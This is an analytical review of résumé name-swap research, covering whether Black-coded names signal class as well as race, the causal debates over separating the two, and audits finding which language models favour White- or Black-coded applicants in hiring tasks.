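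In *Race and gender effects on employer interest in job applicants* (Darolia, Koedel and colleagues, 2016), researchers sent nearly 9,000 résumés to employers in seven American cities, using names that conveyed race and gender without strongly suggesting class. They found little evidence that employers preferred any racial group. They used first names only to show gender and surnames to show race, according to a University of Missouri announcement, *Race and gender may not affect employer interest in resumes* (2016). The fictitious Black applicants were named Washington or Jefferson, the White applicants Anderson or Thompson, and the Hispanic applicants Hernandez or Garcia.

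A surname such as Washington signals class much less than a first name like DaQuan, but it may also fail to convey race. If employers recognised only a third of these applicants as Black, roughly the share Gaddis's survey suggests for such surnames after a White-coded first name, a gap of 3.2 points would shrink to about one. If the résumés were divided equally among three racial groups and employers called back 10% of applicants, the margin of error on the Black–White gap would be about 1.5 points, too wide to detect a one-point gap. So this null result could have occurred even if employers discriminated purely by race, and as much as in 2004.

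The other experiment used more recognisable names. Deming and colleagues (2016) sent out 10,484 résumés to study the value of degrees from for-profit colleges, and also varied the names to signal race. Simonsohn (2016), in *Greg vs. Jamal*, compared their results with those of Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). The overall callback rate was 8.2% in both experiments, but in the newer one employers called back applicants with White-coded names 0.4 percentage points less often than the others. The 95% range ran from 1.3 points against White-coded names to 0.5 points in their favour. An experiment with the 2004 sample size would have had only a 9% chance of detecting a half-point effect, so Simonsohn concluded that the new data were inconsistent with any gap that the earlier experiment could reliably have found.

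Simonsohn suspected that the names explained the difference. The newer experiment used Black-coded names such as Malik, Darius and Andre, which he thought suggested low status less strongly than the earlier experiment's Rasheed, Leroy and Jamal. To test this, he showed 202 people on Mechanical Turk one Black-coded name from each experiment and asked them to compare the two. Their answers supported him more strongly than he had expected. He then asked another 201 people about the race of some of the names. They judged the newer names to be Black somewhat less often than the older ones, but far more often than the control names. He argued that this weaker recognition might shrink the callback gap but should not eliminate it.

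The first author also told Simonsohn that, because of an error in their computer program, the researchers could not tell the résumés with Black-coded names from those with Hispanic names. The finding of no gap therefore comes from comparing White-coded names with the two groups combined. Employers could have discriminated against Black applicants as before while favouring Hispanic ones, but the preference for Hispanic applicants would have to be large. If the two groups were equal in size and the callback rate for Black-coded names was three points below the rate for White-coded names, the rate for Hispanic names would have to have been almost four points above it.

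The result also varied by type of job. For jobs that required a college degree, the range of plausible values included a 2.5-point advantage for White-coded names, so the gap for these jobs may have been close to the one found in 2004. Jobs that didn't require a degree are the better comparison with the 2004 experiment, and for those jobs employers called back White men about four points less often than non-White applicants.

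Simonsohn called his conclusion tentative. The two experiments took place more than a decade apart and differed in more than the names they used, so perceived class is only one possible reason for the different results. He thought the 2004 gap was as consistent with discrimination by status as with discrimination by race. He wanted an experiment that varied the two independently, or that used names pretests had shown to differ only in race. He did not think anyone had run one yet.

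### What people believe about the applicants they choose

In *Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination*, Abel and Burger (2023) recruited 1,500 Americans online to act as employers and asked each for both their beliefs about names and their hiring decisions. The sample was nationally representative by age, race and gender, and 56% had been involved in hiring. The 30 first names belonged to real workers who had transcribed financial receipts in an earlier study, so Abel and Burger had a record of the workers' productivity.

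Each participant saw six names. For each name, they estimated how many of ten people with that name belonged to various racial, age and education groups. They also chose from a list of seven traits, such as responsible or trustworthy, and guessed what share of receipts the worker had transcribed correctly. They then made ten choices between two of the names and earned ten cents each time they picked the more productive worker.

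Participants were 29.6 percentage points less likely to hire a worker they were certain was Black than one they were certain was White. This figure can't be compared directly with a callback gap, because participants had to choose between two people, and most pairs of names differed less clearly in race. The relevant result is how much the figure falls when the analysis holds other beliefs constant.

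| Beliefs held constant | Remaining racial gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6 |
| Age | 27.5 |
| Education | 24.6 |
| Productivity | 21.3 |
| The seven traits | 20.3 |
| All of these | 13.1 |

Of the beliefs measured, perceived education is the closest to perceived class, and it accounts for about a sixth of the gap. A participant who thought a worker had one more year of schooling was about six points more likely to hire them, so the belief clearly affected decisions, but workers who seemed Black were hired less often for other reasons too. Together, the measured beliefs account for more than half of the gap, though it is debatable how many of them are about class. Someone who thinks a worker named Terell is less responsible may be drawing on a stereotype about poor people or one about Black people, and the experiment doesn't show which.

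Perceived productivity is a useful control because participants earned money only by choosing the more productive worker. If they had used class only to judge who would do better work, holding perceived productivity constant should have removed the influence of class. Most of the racial gap remained. But a few survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, and controlling for an imperfect measure removes only part of a belief's effect. In about 30% of choices, participants picked the worker they had earlier rated as less productive. Abel and Burger also did not ask about income or family background, so some of the remaining gap may still be due to class.

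Abel and Burger address part of this problem with another comparison. People disagreed about the race of many names, and were about as likely to think Jackson or Darryl was Black as White. This allowed a comparison of participants who chose between the same two names but had different beliefs about their race. The racial gap was still 15.8 points. The simplest class explanation, that some names sound poor to everybody, can't account for this gap, because an impression that all participants share wouldn't make their decisions differ. The comparison doesn't fully isolate race, since a participant who thinks Jackson is Black may also think he is poorer than other participants do.

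Abel and Burger also repeated the analysis without the most distinctively Black names, such as Shanice, Tyrone and Deshawn. The estimated gap remained almost the same, at about 30 points, which suggests that the result didn't depend on a few names strongly associated with poverty.

Beliefs based on names probably mattered more in this experiment than they do in real hiring. Participants saw only two first names and typically decided in under two seconds. A recruiter with a résumé knows the applicant's education and has less reason to guess it. The experiment shows that people can act on both the race and the education they infer from a name, but it can't show how much of the callback gap comes from each.

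### Whether the name itself does harm

Some of the evidence in this dispute concerns a different question, whether Black people with distinctively Black names do worse in life than those without. Using their California records, Fryer and Levitt found that people with distinctive names had worse outcomes on average, but that the names had no effect on a wide range of outcomes once they controlled for circumstances at birth. Butler and Homola point to three later studies that controlled for background in detail and found that names could have sizeable effects, although those studies were about immigrants' names.

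Fryer and Levitt's result is compatible with the callback experiments. Fryer and Levitt compared Black people with one another, while a callback experiment compares Black-coded names with White-coded ones. An employer who rejects Jamal on paper may also reject a Black applicant named Joshua after meeting him. Jamal's name then affects only when he is rejected, and the two men may have similar careers. Even if the name did no harm over a lifetime, employers might still consider class when they read applications.

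### How much of the gap class could explain

The evidence from human decision-makers makes it unlikely that class explains the whole gap. Two findings are hard to explain by class alone. In the 2004 study, Black-coded names associated with better-educated mothers did not receive noticeably more callbacks, and Abel and Burger found a large racial gap between people judging the same pair of names. Neither finding is conclusive, since the first depends on a few names and the second comes from an online task. But they have different weaknesses, and both suggest that employers respond to race itself.

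The evidence that class has no effect is much weaker. The null results come mainly from studies that measured class poorly, and both studies that asked people directly about class or education found that these impressions were linked to decisions. The null results of Darolia and of Deming can't establish how large the effect is among employers, because one may have failed to convey race and the other lost track of race. A racial callback gap may therefore include some response to perceived class, but none of these studies reliably measures how much.

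## What counts as the effect of race when a name carries several signals

Even if researchers could measure exactly how much of a callback gap comes from perceived class, they would still disagree about whether that part is racial discrimination. An employer may think an applicant is poor because she thinks he is Black, and on some accounts of race the two impressions can't be fully separated. Whether the class part counts as racial discrimination affects what an experiment should hold constant, and therefore which names it should use.

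### Dividing the gap

A causal claim usually compares what happens with and without a cause when everything else is the same. Researchers can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but they can't change an applicant's race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid this problem by studying perceptions of race instead of race itself. In a correspondence study, the employer then receives the treatment, which is the employer's belief that an applicant is Black or White.

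An employer reads a name, forms an impression of the applicant's race and class, and decides whether to call. The total effect of the name is the whole change in the callback rate when a Black-coded name replaces a White-coded one, whatever the employer's reasons. This is what the callback gap measures. The direct effect of race is the gap that would remain if the employer thought both applicants came from the same class. The class-mediated effect is the part of the gap that comes from the difference in perceived class. In the simplest case, the two parts add up:

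total effect = direct effect + (difference in perceived class × effect of class on callbacks)

Suppose the White-coded names in a study rank 0.5 standard deviations above the Black-coded ones in perceived class, and each standard deviation raises the callback rate by 4 percentage points. Class then accounts for 2 points of the gap (0.5 × 4). If the total gap is 3 points, the direct effect of race is the remaining 1 point.

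The "direct effect of race" is only what remains after researchers account for the other signals they measured. If the names also differ in perceived age or birthplace, and employers respond to those differences, their response is counted in the direct effect unless the researchers measure those perceptions too.

The formula also assumes that class matters equally for Black and White applicants. Suppose an employer calls back 10% of White applicants whatever their class, 10% of Black applicants who seem middle-class, and 6% of Black applicants who seem working-class. The direct effect of race is then zero among middle-class applicants and four percentage points among working-class ones. No single number describes both effects, so a researcher would have to report them separately.

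### Class inferred from race, and class inferred from the name

A name can lower an applicant's perceived class in two ways. An employer may believe that Black applicants are generally poorer than White ones, and apply that belief to anyone she takes to be Black. Or the particular name may suggest poverty even compared with other Black-coded names, as DaQuan probably does compared with Jabari.

In the example above, suppose that 0.3 of the 0.5 standard deviations comes from the employer's general belief about Black and White applicants, and 0.2 from the particular names in the study. The general belief then accounts for 1.2 points of the penalty and the choice of names for 0.8. This employer would penalize any applicant it took to be Black by 2.2 points, which combines the direct effect and the effect of the general belief. The other 0.8 points would disappear if the researchers used more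 typical names.

There is a good case for counting the 1.2 points as racial discrimination. The employer uses the applicant's race to guess something unfavourable about him, and turns him away because of the guess. She might treat a White applicant the same way if she knew he was poor, but she doesn't assume that White applicants are poor. In *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, the economist Rose (2022) says that employers discriminate if they act on perceived race, whether out of prejudice or to predict something else, and this employer does the latter.

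The 0.8 points are a flaw in the experiment if its purpose is to measure how employers treat Black applicants in general, because the same employers would produce a different gap with another set of equally recognisable Black-coded names. The 0.8 points still matter to people who have the names the experiment used.

The birth records behind the 2004 experiment give a rough idea of how large this flaw could be. The 31-point difference in mothers' schooling between the White and Black women's names is more than twice the difference of about 14 points among all White and Black girls in the records. If employers' impressions had matched the records, the choice of names would have produced more than half of the class difference between the women's names and about two-fifths of it between the men's. Employers don't see these records, so the real proportions could be quite different.

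### Why careful naming can't make the applicants equivalent

In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) formally define information equivalence. They show that if an experimenter's wording also changes other beliefs that matter to the decision, the measured effect need not be related to the one the experimenter wanted to measure.

Dafoe and colleagues tested this on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and was described as either a democracy or not a democracy. Respondents who read that it was a democracy gave different answers about all ten background characteristics they were asked about. For example, they were more likely to think the country was rich, mostly Christian and an American ally. The researchers explain this with a model of a "realistic Bayesian" reader, who knows roughly which characteristics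 go together in the real world and uses one to guess the others.

Such a reader would lower her estimate of an applicant's class on learning that he was Black, as long as Black Americans were poorer on average, even if his name were perfectly typical of Black applicants. Choosing better names can remove the class signal of a name like DaQuan, but it can't stop readers from inferring class from race, so information equivalence would still fail.

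Researchers can try to block the inference by telling readers more about the applicant. In another experiment, Dafoe and colleagues described welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. When the description also assessed the applicant as a worker, respondents' beliefs about the two women differed less on most of the characteristics measured. But their beliefs still differed on whether each woman had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

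Information equivalence doesn't determine whether class should be equal. In the simplest version of the theory, the background beliefs that must stay the same are about things the cause under study doesn't affect. A country's location doesn't change when it becomes a democracy, so beliefs about location should stay the same. It is less clear whether beliefs about class should, because a family's race has affected its access to schools, housing and jobs. Dafoe and colleagues allow researchers to hold such a characteristic fixed, but say researchers must then be clear about what effect they are estimating. They also admit that it is hard to imagine a random process that would assign someone's race independently of their background.

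### Whether class is part of race

If race is partly made up of class, removing class from the comparison removes some of what the researcher set out to study. In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) argue that researchers should treat race as a collection of elements instead of a single fixed trait. In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (2015), Wasow quotes the news site's examples of these elements: skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status.

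Sen and Wasow think researchers can make causal claims about race if they study its elements, and suggest two kinds of design. One measures how people respond to a racial cue, as name-swap studies do. The other compares people within a racial group who differ in one element that can change. On this view, the direct effect in the formula is the effect of the elements other than class, which is legitimate to measure but isn't the effect of the whole bundle.

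The legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann (2019) goes further in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, arguing that correspondence studies can't isolate the effect of race alone because "there is no such thing to measure". She starts from the constructivist view that racial categories have no biological basis and were produced by history, including slavery, segregation and immigration law. Skin colour and names matter to employers because of what that history has taught people to associate with them. If Black skin or a Black-coded name were only a physical mark or a sound, rejecting someone for it would be an arbitrary personal quirk, like rejecting someone for having freckles, and there would be no reason for special laws against it.

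According to Kohler-Hausmann, race also changes the meaning of everything else on a résumé. If a Black applicant and a White applicant both list a high school diploma, an employer may assume that the Black applicant's school was worse, because of segregation and the neglect of Black schools. A researcher could name the same school on both résumés, but if most of its students are White, the employer may wonder how the Black applicant got in. So even when the credentials match, the employer doesn't see two applicants who differ only in race.

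Kohler-Hausmann still thinks correspondence studies provide evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that applicants with the credentials used in the studies ought to get the same response whatever their race. In her view, the studies count as evidence because of this moral judgement about fair treatment, whereas researchers credit their experimental method.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, apply this reasoning to socioeconomic status. If perceiving someone as Black includes no belief about status, status is a confounder and researchers should remove its influence. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find that premise implausible, partly because surveys show that Black-coded names change beliefs about status. But if the belief is part of perceiving race, holding it constant removes part of the effect that researchers say they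 are measuring. Researchers may still have a good reason to hold it constant, for example if they think employers are entitled to consider class. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that researchers often present this moral choice as a purely statistical one.

These arguments are strongest against the claim that a comparison with class held fixed reveals the effect of "race itself". The comparison can still tell us whether an employer calls back a middle-class White applicant more often than a Black applicant she considers equally middle-class. A gap would be hard to excuse as a preference about class. But finding no gap wouldn't show that she doesn't discriminate, since she might still be rejecting many Black applicants because she assumes they are poor.

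Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, also defends counterfactual tests. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Society creates the extra value of an original, and nobody can turn a forgery into one, but a researcher can test whether authenticity affects the price by changing what buyers are told. Similarly, an experimenter can change the name that signals race without claiming that race is only a name. Weinberger adds that a person's claim of racial discrimination would be weaker if they would have been treated the same had they been of another race. Such a claim seems hard to assess without a counterfactual.

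Weinberger accepts that some settings don't allow this kind of test. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with actors of the opposite gender copying each candidate's words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male version of Hillary Clinton than they had to the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. A smile means something different on a man, so the researchers had changed more than the candidate's gender. Weinberger thinks a name on a résumé is easier to isolate. But he concedes that his account doesn't provide a way to separate race from class, because choosing a signal already assumes some view of where one ends and the other begins.

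### How matching on class can weaken the racial signal

Rose turns the constructivist view into an economic model. In it, a decision-maker combines everything she observes about a person into a perception of race, on a scale from 0 (most White) to 1 (most Black). Her decision depends on that perception and may also depend directly on the same observations. A name works as a test of discrimination if it changes perceived race and meets the exclusion restriction, meaning that it affects the decision only through perceived race.

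In this model, class can affect perceived race. Rose cites an experiment in which people were more likely to classify the same face as White when it appeared with a suit and tie than with a janitor's overalls. Names can work the same way. Rose compares two names from Gaddis's data, Bria and Tamika, that are about equally distinctive in birth records. Nearly 90% of respondents associated Tamika with being Black, but fewer than 30% did so for Bria, which better-educated mothers tend to choose. Replacing Tamika with Bria to match applicants on class would therefore also weaken the racial signal.

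The same problem affects studies that use statistical controls. Rose analysed a survey of American workers in which the wage gap between Black and White respondents was about 25%. The gap fell to about 5% when he compared people of similar background, education and test scores, but those people also sounded more alike. Listeners judged the respondents' race from recordings, and the difference between the shares of Black and White speakers they classified as Black fell from 28 percentage points to 11 with the same controls. If employers judged race entirely by speech, the wage gap relative to this difference in perceived race would have fallen by only about half, instead of by four-fifths.

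Rose recommends measuring perceived race and, where possible, using it to correct the estimate. For names, this means dividing the callback gap by the difference in how often readers think the applicants are Black. In the earlier example, employers ignored class but recognised some Black-coded names more often than others. Dividing the gaps of 3.7 and 2.4 points by the recognition rates of 91.8% and 59.5% gives the same penalty of about 4 points. The correction removes the effect of weak recognition, but not any response to a name's class signal.

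### Beliefs about how much applicants vary

Names can produce a misleading gap even if employers think that Black and White applicants are equally good on average. Heckman and Siegelman showed in 1993 that this can happen when qualities that researchers don't observe vary more in one group than in the other. In a study that uses only paper applications, employers' beliefs about that variation are what matter. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, notes that the resulting bias can run in either direction, even when the qualifications on paper are identical.

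Suppose employers want applicants whose ability exceeds a high standard, and their callback rate equals the share they expect to exceed it. If ability follows a bell curve and the standard is 1.4 standard deviations above the average for a given résumé, that share is 8.1%. Now suppose employers believe that White applicants have the same average ability but are spread out 10% more widely. They will expect 10.2% of White applicants to exceed the standard. The gap of 2.1 points equals the headline gap in the 2022 experiment on large companies, although these employers have no preference for either race and don't think White applicants are better on average.

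The gap would reverse if the résumé were strong enough, because a wider spread helps a group when most applicants fall short of the standard but hurts it when most exceed it. If the average applicant were 1.4 standard deviations above the standard, for example, employers would expect 91.9% of Black applicants and 89.8% of White applicants to exceed it.

Rose's definition would still count both gaps as discrimination, since employers are using race to predict how much applicants vary. But a gap measured with résumés of one quality might disappear or reverse with résumés of another, so it can't show which group employers generally prefer.

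Neumark's correction requires a study in which the résumés vary in something employers value, such as experience. If employers think a group varies widely, a given improvement in the résumé has less effect on whether they think an applicant exceeds the standard. Researchers can therefore estimate the relative spread of the two groups by comparing how strongly callbacks respond to better résumés in each group, and then adjust for it. This assumes that employers value the same improvement equally in both groups.

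The 2004 experiment shows why that assumption matters. Better résumés seemed to help applicants with White-coded names more, though this may have been chance. One possible reason is that employers thought Black applicants varied more. Because most applications failed, that belief would have raised callbacks for Black-coded names, and the callback gap would understate the preference for White applicants. But employers may have paid less attention to the qualifications of applicants with Black-coded names, which would violate Neumark's assumption.

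### Which arguments apply to language models

The total effect of a name means the same thing for a language model as for an employer, but for a model it is harder to divide into parts. A model might give an applicant a lower score without forming anything like an impression of class. Researchers can ask a model what class a name suggests, but its answer shows only that it can make the association, not that the association affected its score.

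Information equivalence is likely to fail for models too. They learn from human-written text in which names, race, neighbourhoods and incomes occur together, so they can pick up the same correlations that a realistic Bayesian reader uses. A model could infer class from race as well as from a particular name, and the reasons for treating these two inferences differently would be the same as for employers. Rose's warning about recognition also applies, because if a model doesn't associate Bria with Black people, its response to that name is weak evidence of how it treats Black applicants.

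Kohler-Hausmann claims that race changes the meaning of credentials. Audits can test whether this holds for a model by checking whether it treats the same diploma differently under different names. Her moral argument doesn't depend on whether a person or a program makes the decision. A model could also respond to something with no social meaning, such as an unusual spelling, much as an employer might dislike freckles. This could still produce an adverse impact if the spelling were more common among Black applicants.

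Weinberger's condition that researchers should be able to isolate the signal is easier to meet with a model that sees only the text researchers supply than with an employer, who can look an applicant up online.

Heckman and Siegelman's objection is most relevant when a model has to answer yes or no, because the answer might then depend on how likely an applicant is to fall below some standard. An estimate of average performance need not depend on the spread of performance. Auditors can check for this problem by testing the same names on weak, average and strong résumés. A consistent preference for White applicants would favour them at every level, while a difference in assumed spread could favour them on weak résumés and count against them on strong ones.

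## What name-swap audits of language models have found, and which names they used

Some audits of language models find that the models favour applicants with White-coded names, as employers did in the field experiments, while others find that they favour applicants with Black-coded names or find no reliable difference. The audits also take their names from different sources, and few have checked what class the names suggest, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the names.

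### Early audits

Several early audits found that models disadvantaged minority applicants. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) studied résumé retrieval, in which a model searches résumés for the best matches to a job, and found that résumés with White-coded names often ranked above those with Black-coded names. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions...?*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had models write hiring emails and found penalties for minority applicants. Lippens's experiment with ChatGPT also found penalties.

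Other audits from the same period found the opposite, or no difference. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested 70 kinds of high-stakes decision and found favouritism towards women and minorities. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) repeated parts of the 2004 experiment on a few models and found no racial or gender bias.

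Some audits found gaps in both directions. In *"You Gotta Be a Doctor, Lin"*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured some groups when comparing candidates for a job, but penalised the same groups when recommending salaries one person at a time. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) had models score about 361,000 résumés with randomised identities and found systematic gaps that varied in direction.

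In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview, and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three Texas universities, chosen at random without regard to race. They gave each model the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and asked it to summarise the candidate's qualifications and rate from 1 to 5 whether the district should hire them.

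Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions of an application moderately higher than White ones, and women moderately higher than men. The racial differences were smaller in Mistral's models. The researchers then varied the task for GPT-3.5 by rewording the instructions, removing the interview, skipping the summary, telling the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, and moving the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. The general pattern persisted in every variation.

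### The change of direction after GPT-3.5-turbo

Gao and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of older and newer models, because they gave all 14 the same postings, profiles and instructions. In the table, a positive gap means that the model accepted White-coded names more often, and a negative one that it accepted Black-coded names more often. (The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

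| Model | Release | Share accepted | Gap in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 |
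| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |

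All 13 newer models favoured applicants with Black-coded names. The difference was statistically significant for nine of them, and for seven after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo instead favoured applicants with White-coded names, rejecting about 10% of applicants with Black-coded names and 8% of those with White-coded names. This gap looks small as a share of acceptances because the model accepted almost everyone.

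Gao and colleagues suggest that the change came from post-training, in which developers adjust how a model responds after it has learned from a large body of text. By their explanation, GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced the preference for White applicants in its training text, later post-training pushed models past neutrality, and better methods then brought them back towards it. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, with gaps of +2.12, −0.61, −0.16 and −0.14 points in order of release.

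The return to neutrality doesn't hold across developers. The average preference for Black-coded names was about 1.0 point among models released in 2024, 0.5 points among those from 2025 and 0.9 points among those from 2026. GLM-5.1, one of the newest, had the second-largest gap in favor of Black-coded names. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the table from before 2024, so the earlier part of the trend depends on that one model.

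The researchers also ran the experiment by gender, and argue that the same mechanism shifted models towards both minority and female applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models significantly favoured women. The race and gender gaps have a correlation of about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, but roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points and had almost no racial gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap and favoured women by only 0.84 points. Post-training may still explain both shifts, despite the lack of correlation among the newer models.

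Many decisions can also change when the gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 pairs (11.7%), but these differences favored each group almost equally often. Some may be responses to particular names. Others may be noise, since the researchers did not measure the noise floor.

### Smaller effects in recent audits

Morla and colleagues also found a slight disadvantage for White-coded names, mainly men's. They wrote 24 short candidate profiles and presented each under six names, a man's and a woman's for each of three racial groups (White, Black and Hispanic). Three Anthropic models and Llama-3.1-8B decided whether to advance each candidate and gave a score from 0 to 100. The researchers also varied the instructions, for example by asking the model to reason first or to imagine a discussion between two reviewers.

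Their benchmark covers lending and medical triage as well as hiring. Four of the 34 combinations of model, task and instructions showed statistically significant differences between the groups of names after correction, and all four were in hiring. In each, White men's names had the lowest average score, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group. In one of them, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0% of applicants with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names.

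The direction of the difference is less certain than those four results suggest. The statistical test shows that the model does not treat the groups alike, but not which group it treats differently. The largest spread in the hiring results, 4.5 points, came from Claude Haiku when it had to reason before answering, with Black men's names scoring lowest. That result narrowly missed statistical significance.

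Perceived class would not easily explain why White men's names scored lowest. In the 2004 experiment that supplied these names, the mothers of people with the White men's names were, on average, as educated as the mothers of people with the White women's names. A model that marked down applicants who seemed well-off should have marked down both groups. A response to gender, or to the combination of race and gender, fits the scores better.

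Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models and found even less evidence of discrimination. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For hiring, they combined 12 profiles from Morla's benchmark with 40 names and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and triage was statistically significant after correction.

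The hiring ratings were still slightly higher for Black-coded names, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, with a 95% range from 0.002 to 0.092. The direction was the same in four of the five models. Shortlisting rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points. After collecting more rankings, the researchers also ruled out, with reasonable confidence, an average penalty for Black-coded names of more than 0.052 places in a list of four. These results exclude large average effects in this setting, but they are compatible with a small preference like the one in Gao's newer models.

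Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in résumé scores in *Bias in the Tails*. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from job histories and official descriptions of occupational tasks, and matched them with real job postings. When GPT-4o-mini scored each candidate's fit from 1 to 10, Black women's and Hispanic women's names averaged 5.66, and White men's names 5.50. Black-coded names scored about a tenth of a point higher than White-coded names of the same gender.

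Most of the study concerned summaries, because an employer might have one model summarise a résumé and then a person or another model judge the summary. Four models produced nearly a million summaries, each with three factual sentences and one on how well the applicant suited the job. When GPT-4o-mini scored the full summaries, the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups shrank to 0.02 points. The summaries didn't mention surnames or gender and almost never included first names, so a name could affect the score only by changing the summary's wording.

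Scores based on the evaluative sentence alone differed little between groups on average but varied more for individual applicants. Among summaries written by Google's Gemma model, the eight versions of a candidate differed by at least two points in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% when GPT-4o-mini read the original résumé. Much of this variation probably has little to do with names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large shift in tone, rerunning the request under the same name also produced one.

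### Where the names came from

In the table, "group" means a combination of race and gender.

| Audit | Source of the names | First names per group | Perceived class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | North Carolina voter file | 20 | Neither measured nor matched |
| Gao and colleagues | Lists from the 2004 and 2022 field experiments | Up to 19 | Neither measured nor matched |
| Morla and colleagues | Mostly the 2004 experiment; Hispanic names from Social Security and census data | 5 | Measured but not matched |
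| Vohra and Ravikiran | Elder and Hayes's database of rated names | 5 | Neither measured nor matched |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Voter records from six Southern states and mortgage data | 40 | Neither measured nor matched |

Names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment recur in two of these five audits. Morla's benchmark uses ten Black-coded and ten White-coded first names, all but DeShawn from that experiment. Gao's audit combines the 2004 list with the list from the 2022 experiment, which reused the 2004 names and added ten per group. The 2004 names therefore make up about half of Gao's first names, or more if names on both lists were twice as likely to be selected.

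Any audit that reuses these names also carries over their differences in mothers' education and perceived age. Age should matter less in Gao's audit, which held age constant across profiles, than in Morla's, which left it out. Morla's team did check perceived class, and found that people often read the Black-coded names as lower in status but never read the White-coded names that way.

Repeating an audit with the same names can't separate the effect of race from that of class. If ten teams test ten models with Lakisha and Emily, their results may agree because the models respond to race, or because the two names also differ in class. Using the same list makes it easier to compare models, but results from an independent list would provide better evidence that a gap isn't specific to those names.

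Newer lists avoid the 2004 names, but their names may still differ in perceived class. Gaebler and colleagues took 100,000 names from the voter file and converted them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. They trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from the embeddings, and kept the 20 names that it assigned to each group with the most confidence. Language models should find it easy to infer race from these names, and most of the audited models did identify the intended race more than 90% of the time. But readers recognise Black-coded names more easily when less educated mothers tend to choose them, so choosing the names that signal race most clearly could also favour names that readers associate with a lower class.

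*Bias in the Tails* uses 320 first names from the 2024 study by Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, who excluded very rare names and required at least a 90% probability that a person with the name belonged to the intended racial group. The researchers did not select names by class, but part of their data came from mortgage records, which might have reduced the class difference because mortgage applicants are generally better off than other people.

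The later study also gave everyone in a racial group the same surname: Washington for Black applicants, Schwartz for White, Vazquez for Hispanic and Yang for Asian. Averaging over 40 first names per group doesn't remove the effect of a surname they all share. Many Americans associate Schwartz with Jewish families, for example, so a model's response to that association would count as a response to White applicants in general.

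### How inherited class signals affect the gap

A difference in perceived class can create a racial gap in an audit's results, hide one or reverse its direction. Suppose the Black-coded names in an audit rank half a standard deviation below the White-coded ones in perceived class, and the model accepts two percentage points more applicants for each standard deviation of class. Class alone would then give White-coded names a one-point advantage. The gap the audit finds also depends on how the model responds to race.

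| Effect of race alone | Effect of class | Gap in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 point for White-coded names | 1 point for White-coded names |
| 1 point for Black-coded names | 1 point for White-coded names | None |
| 0.5 points for Black-coded names | 1 point for White-coded names | 0.5 points for White-coded names |
| 3 points for Black-coded names | 1 point for White-coded names | 2 points for Black-coded names |

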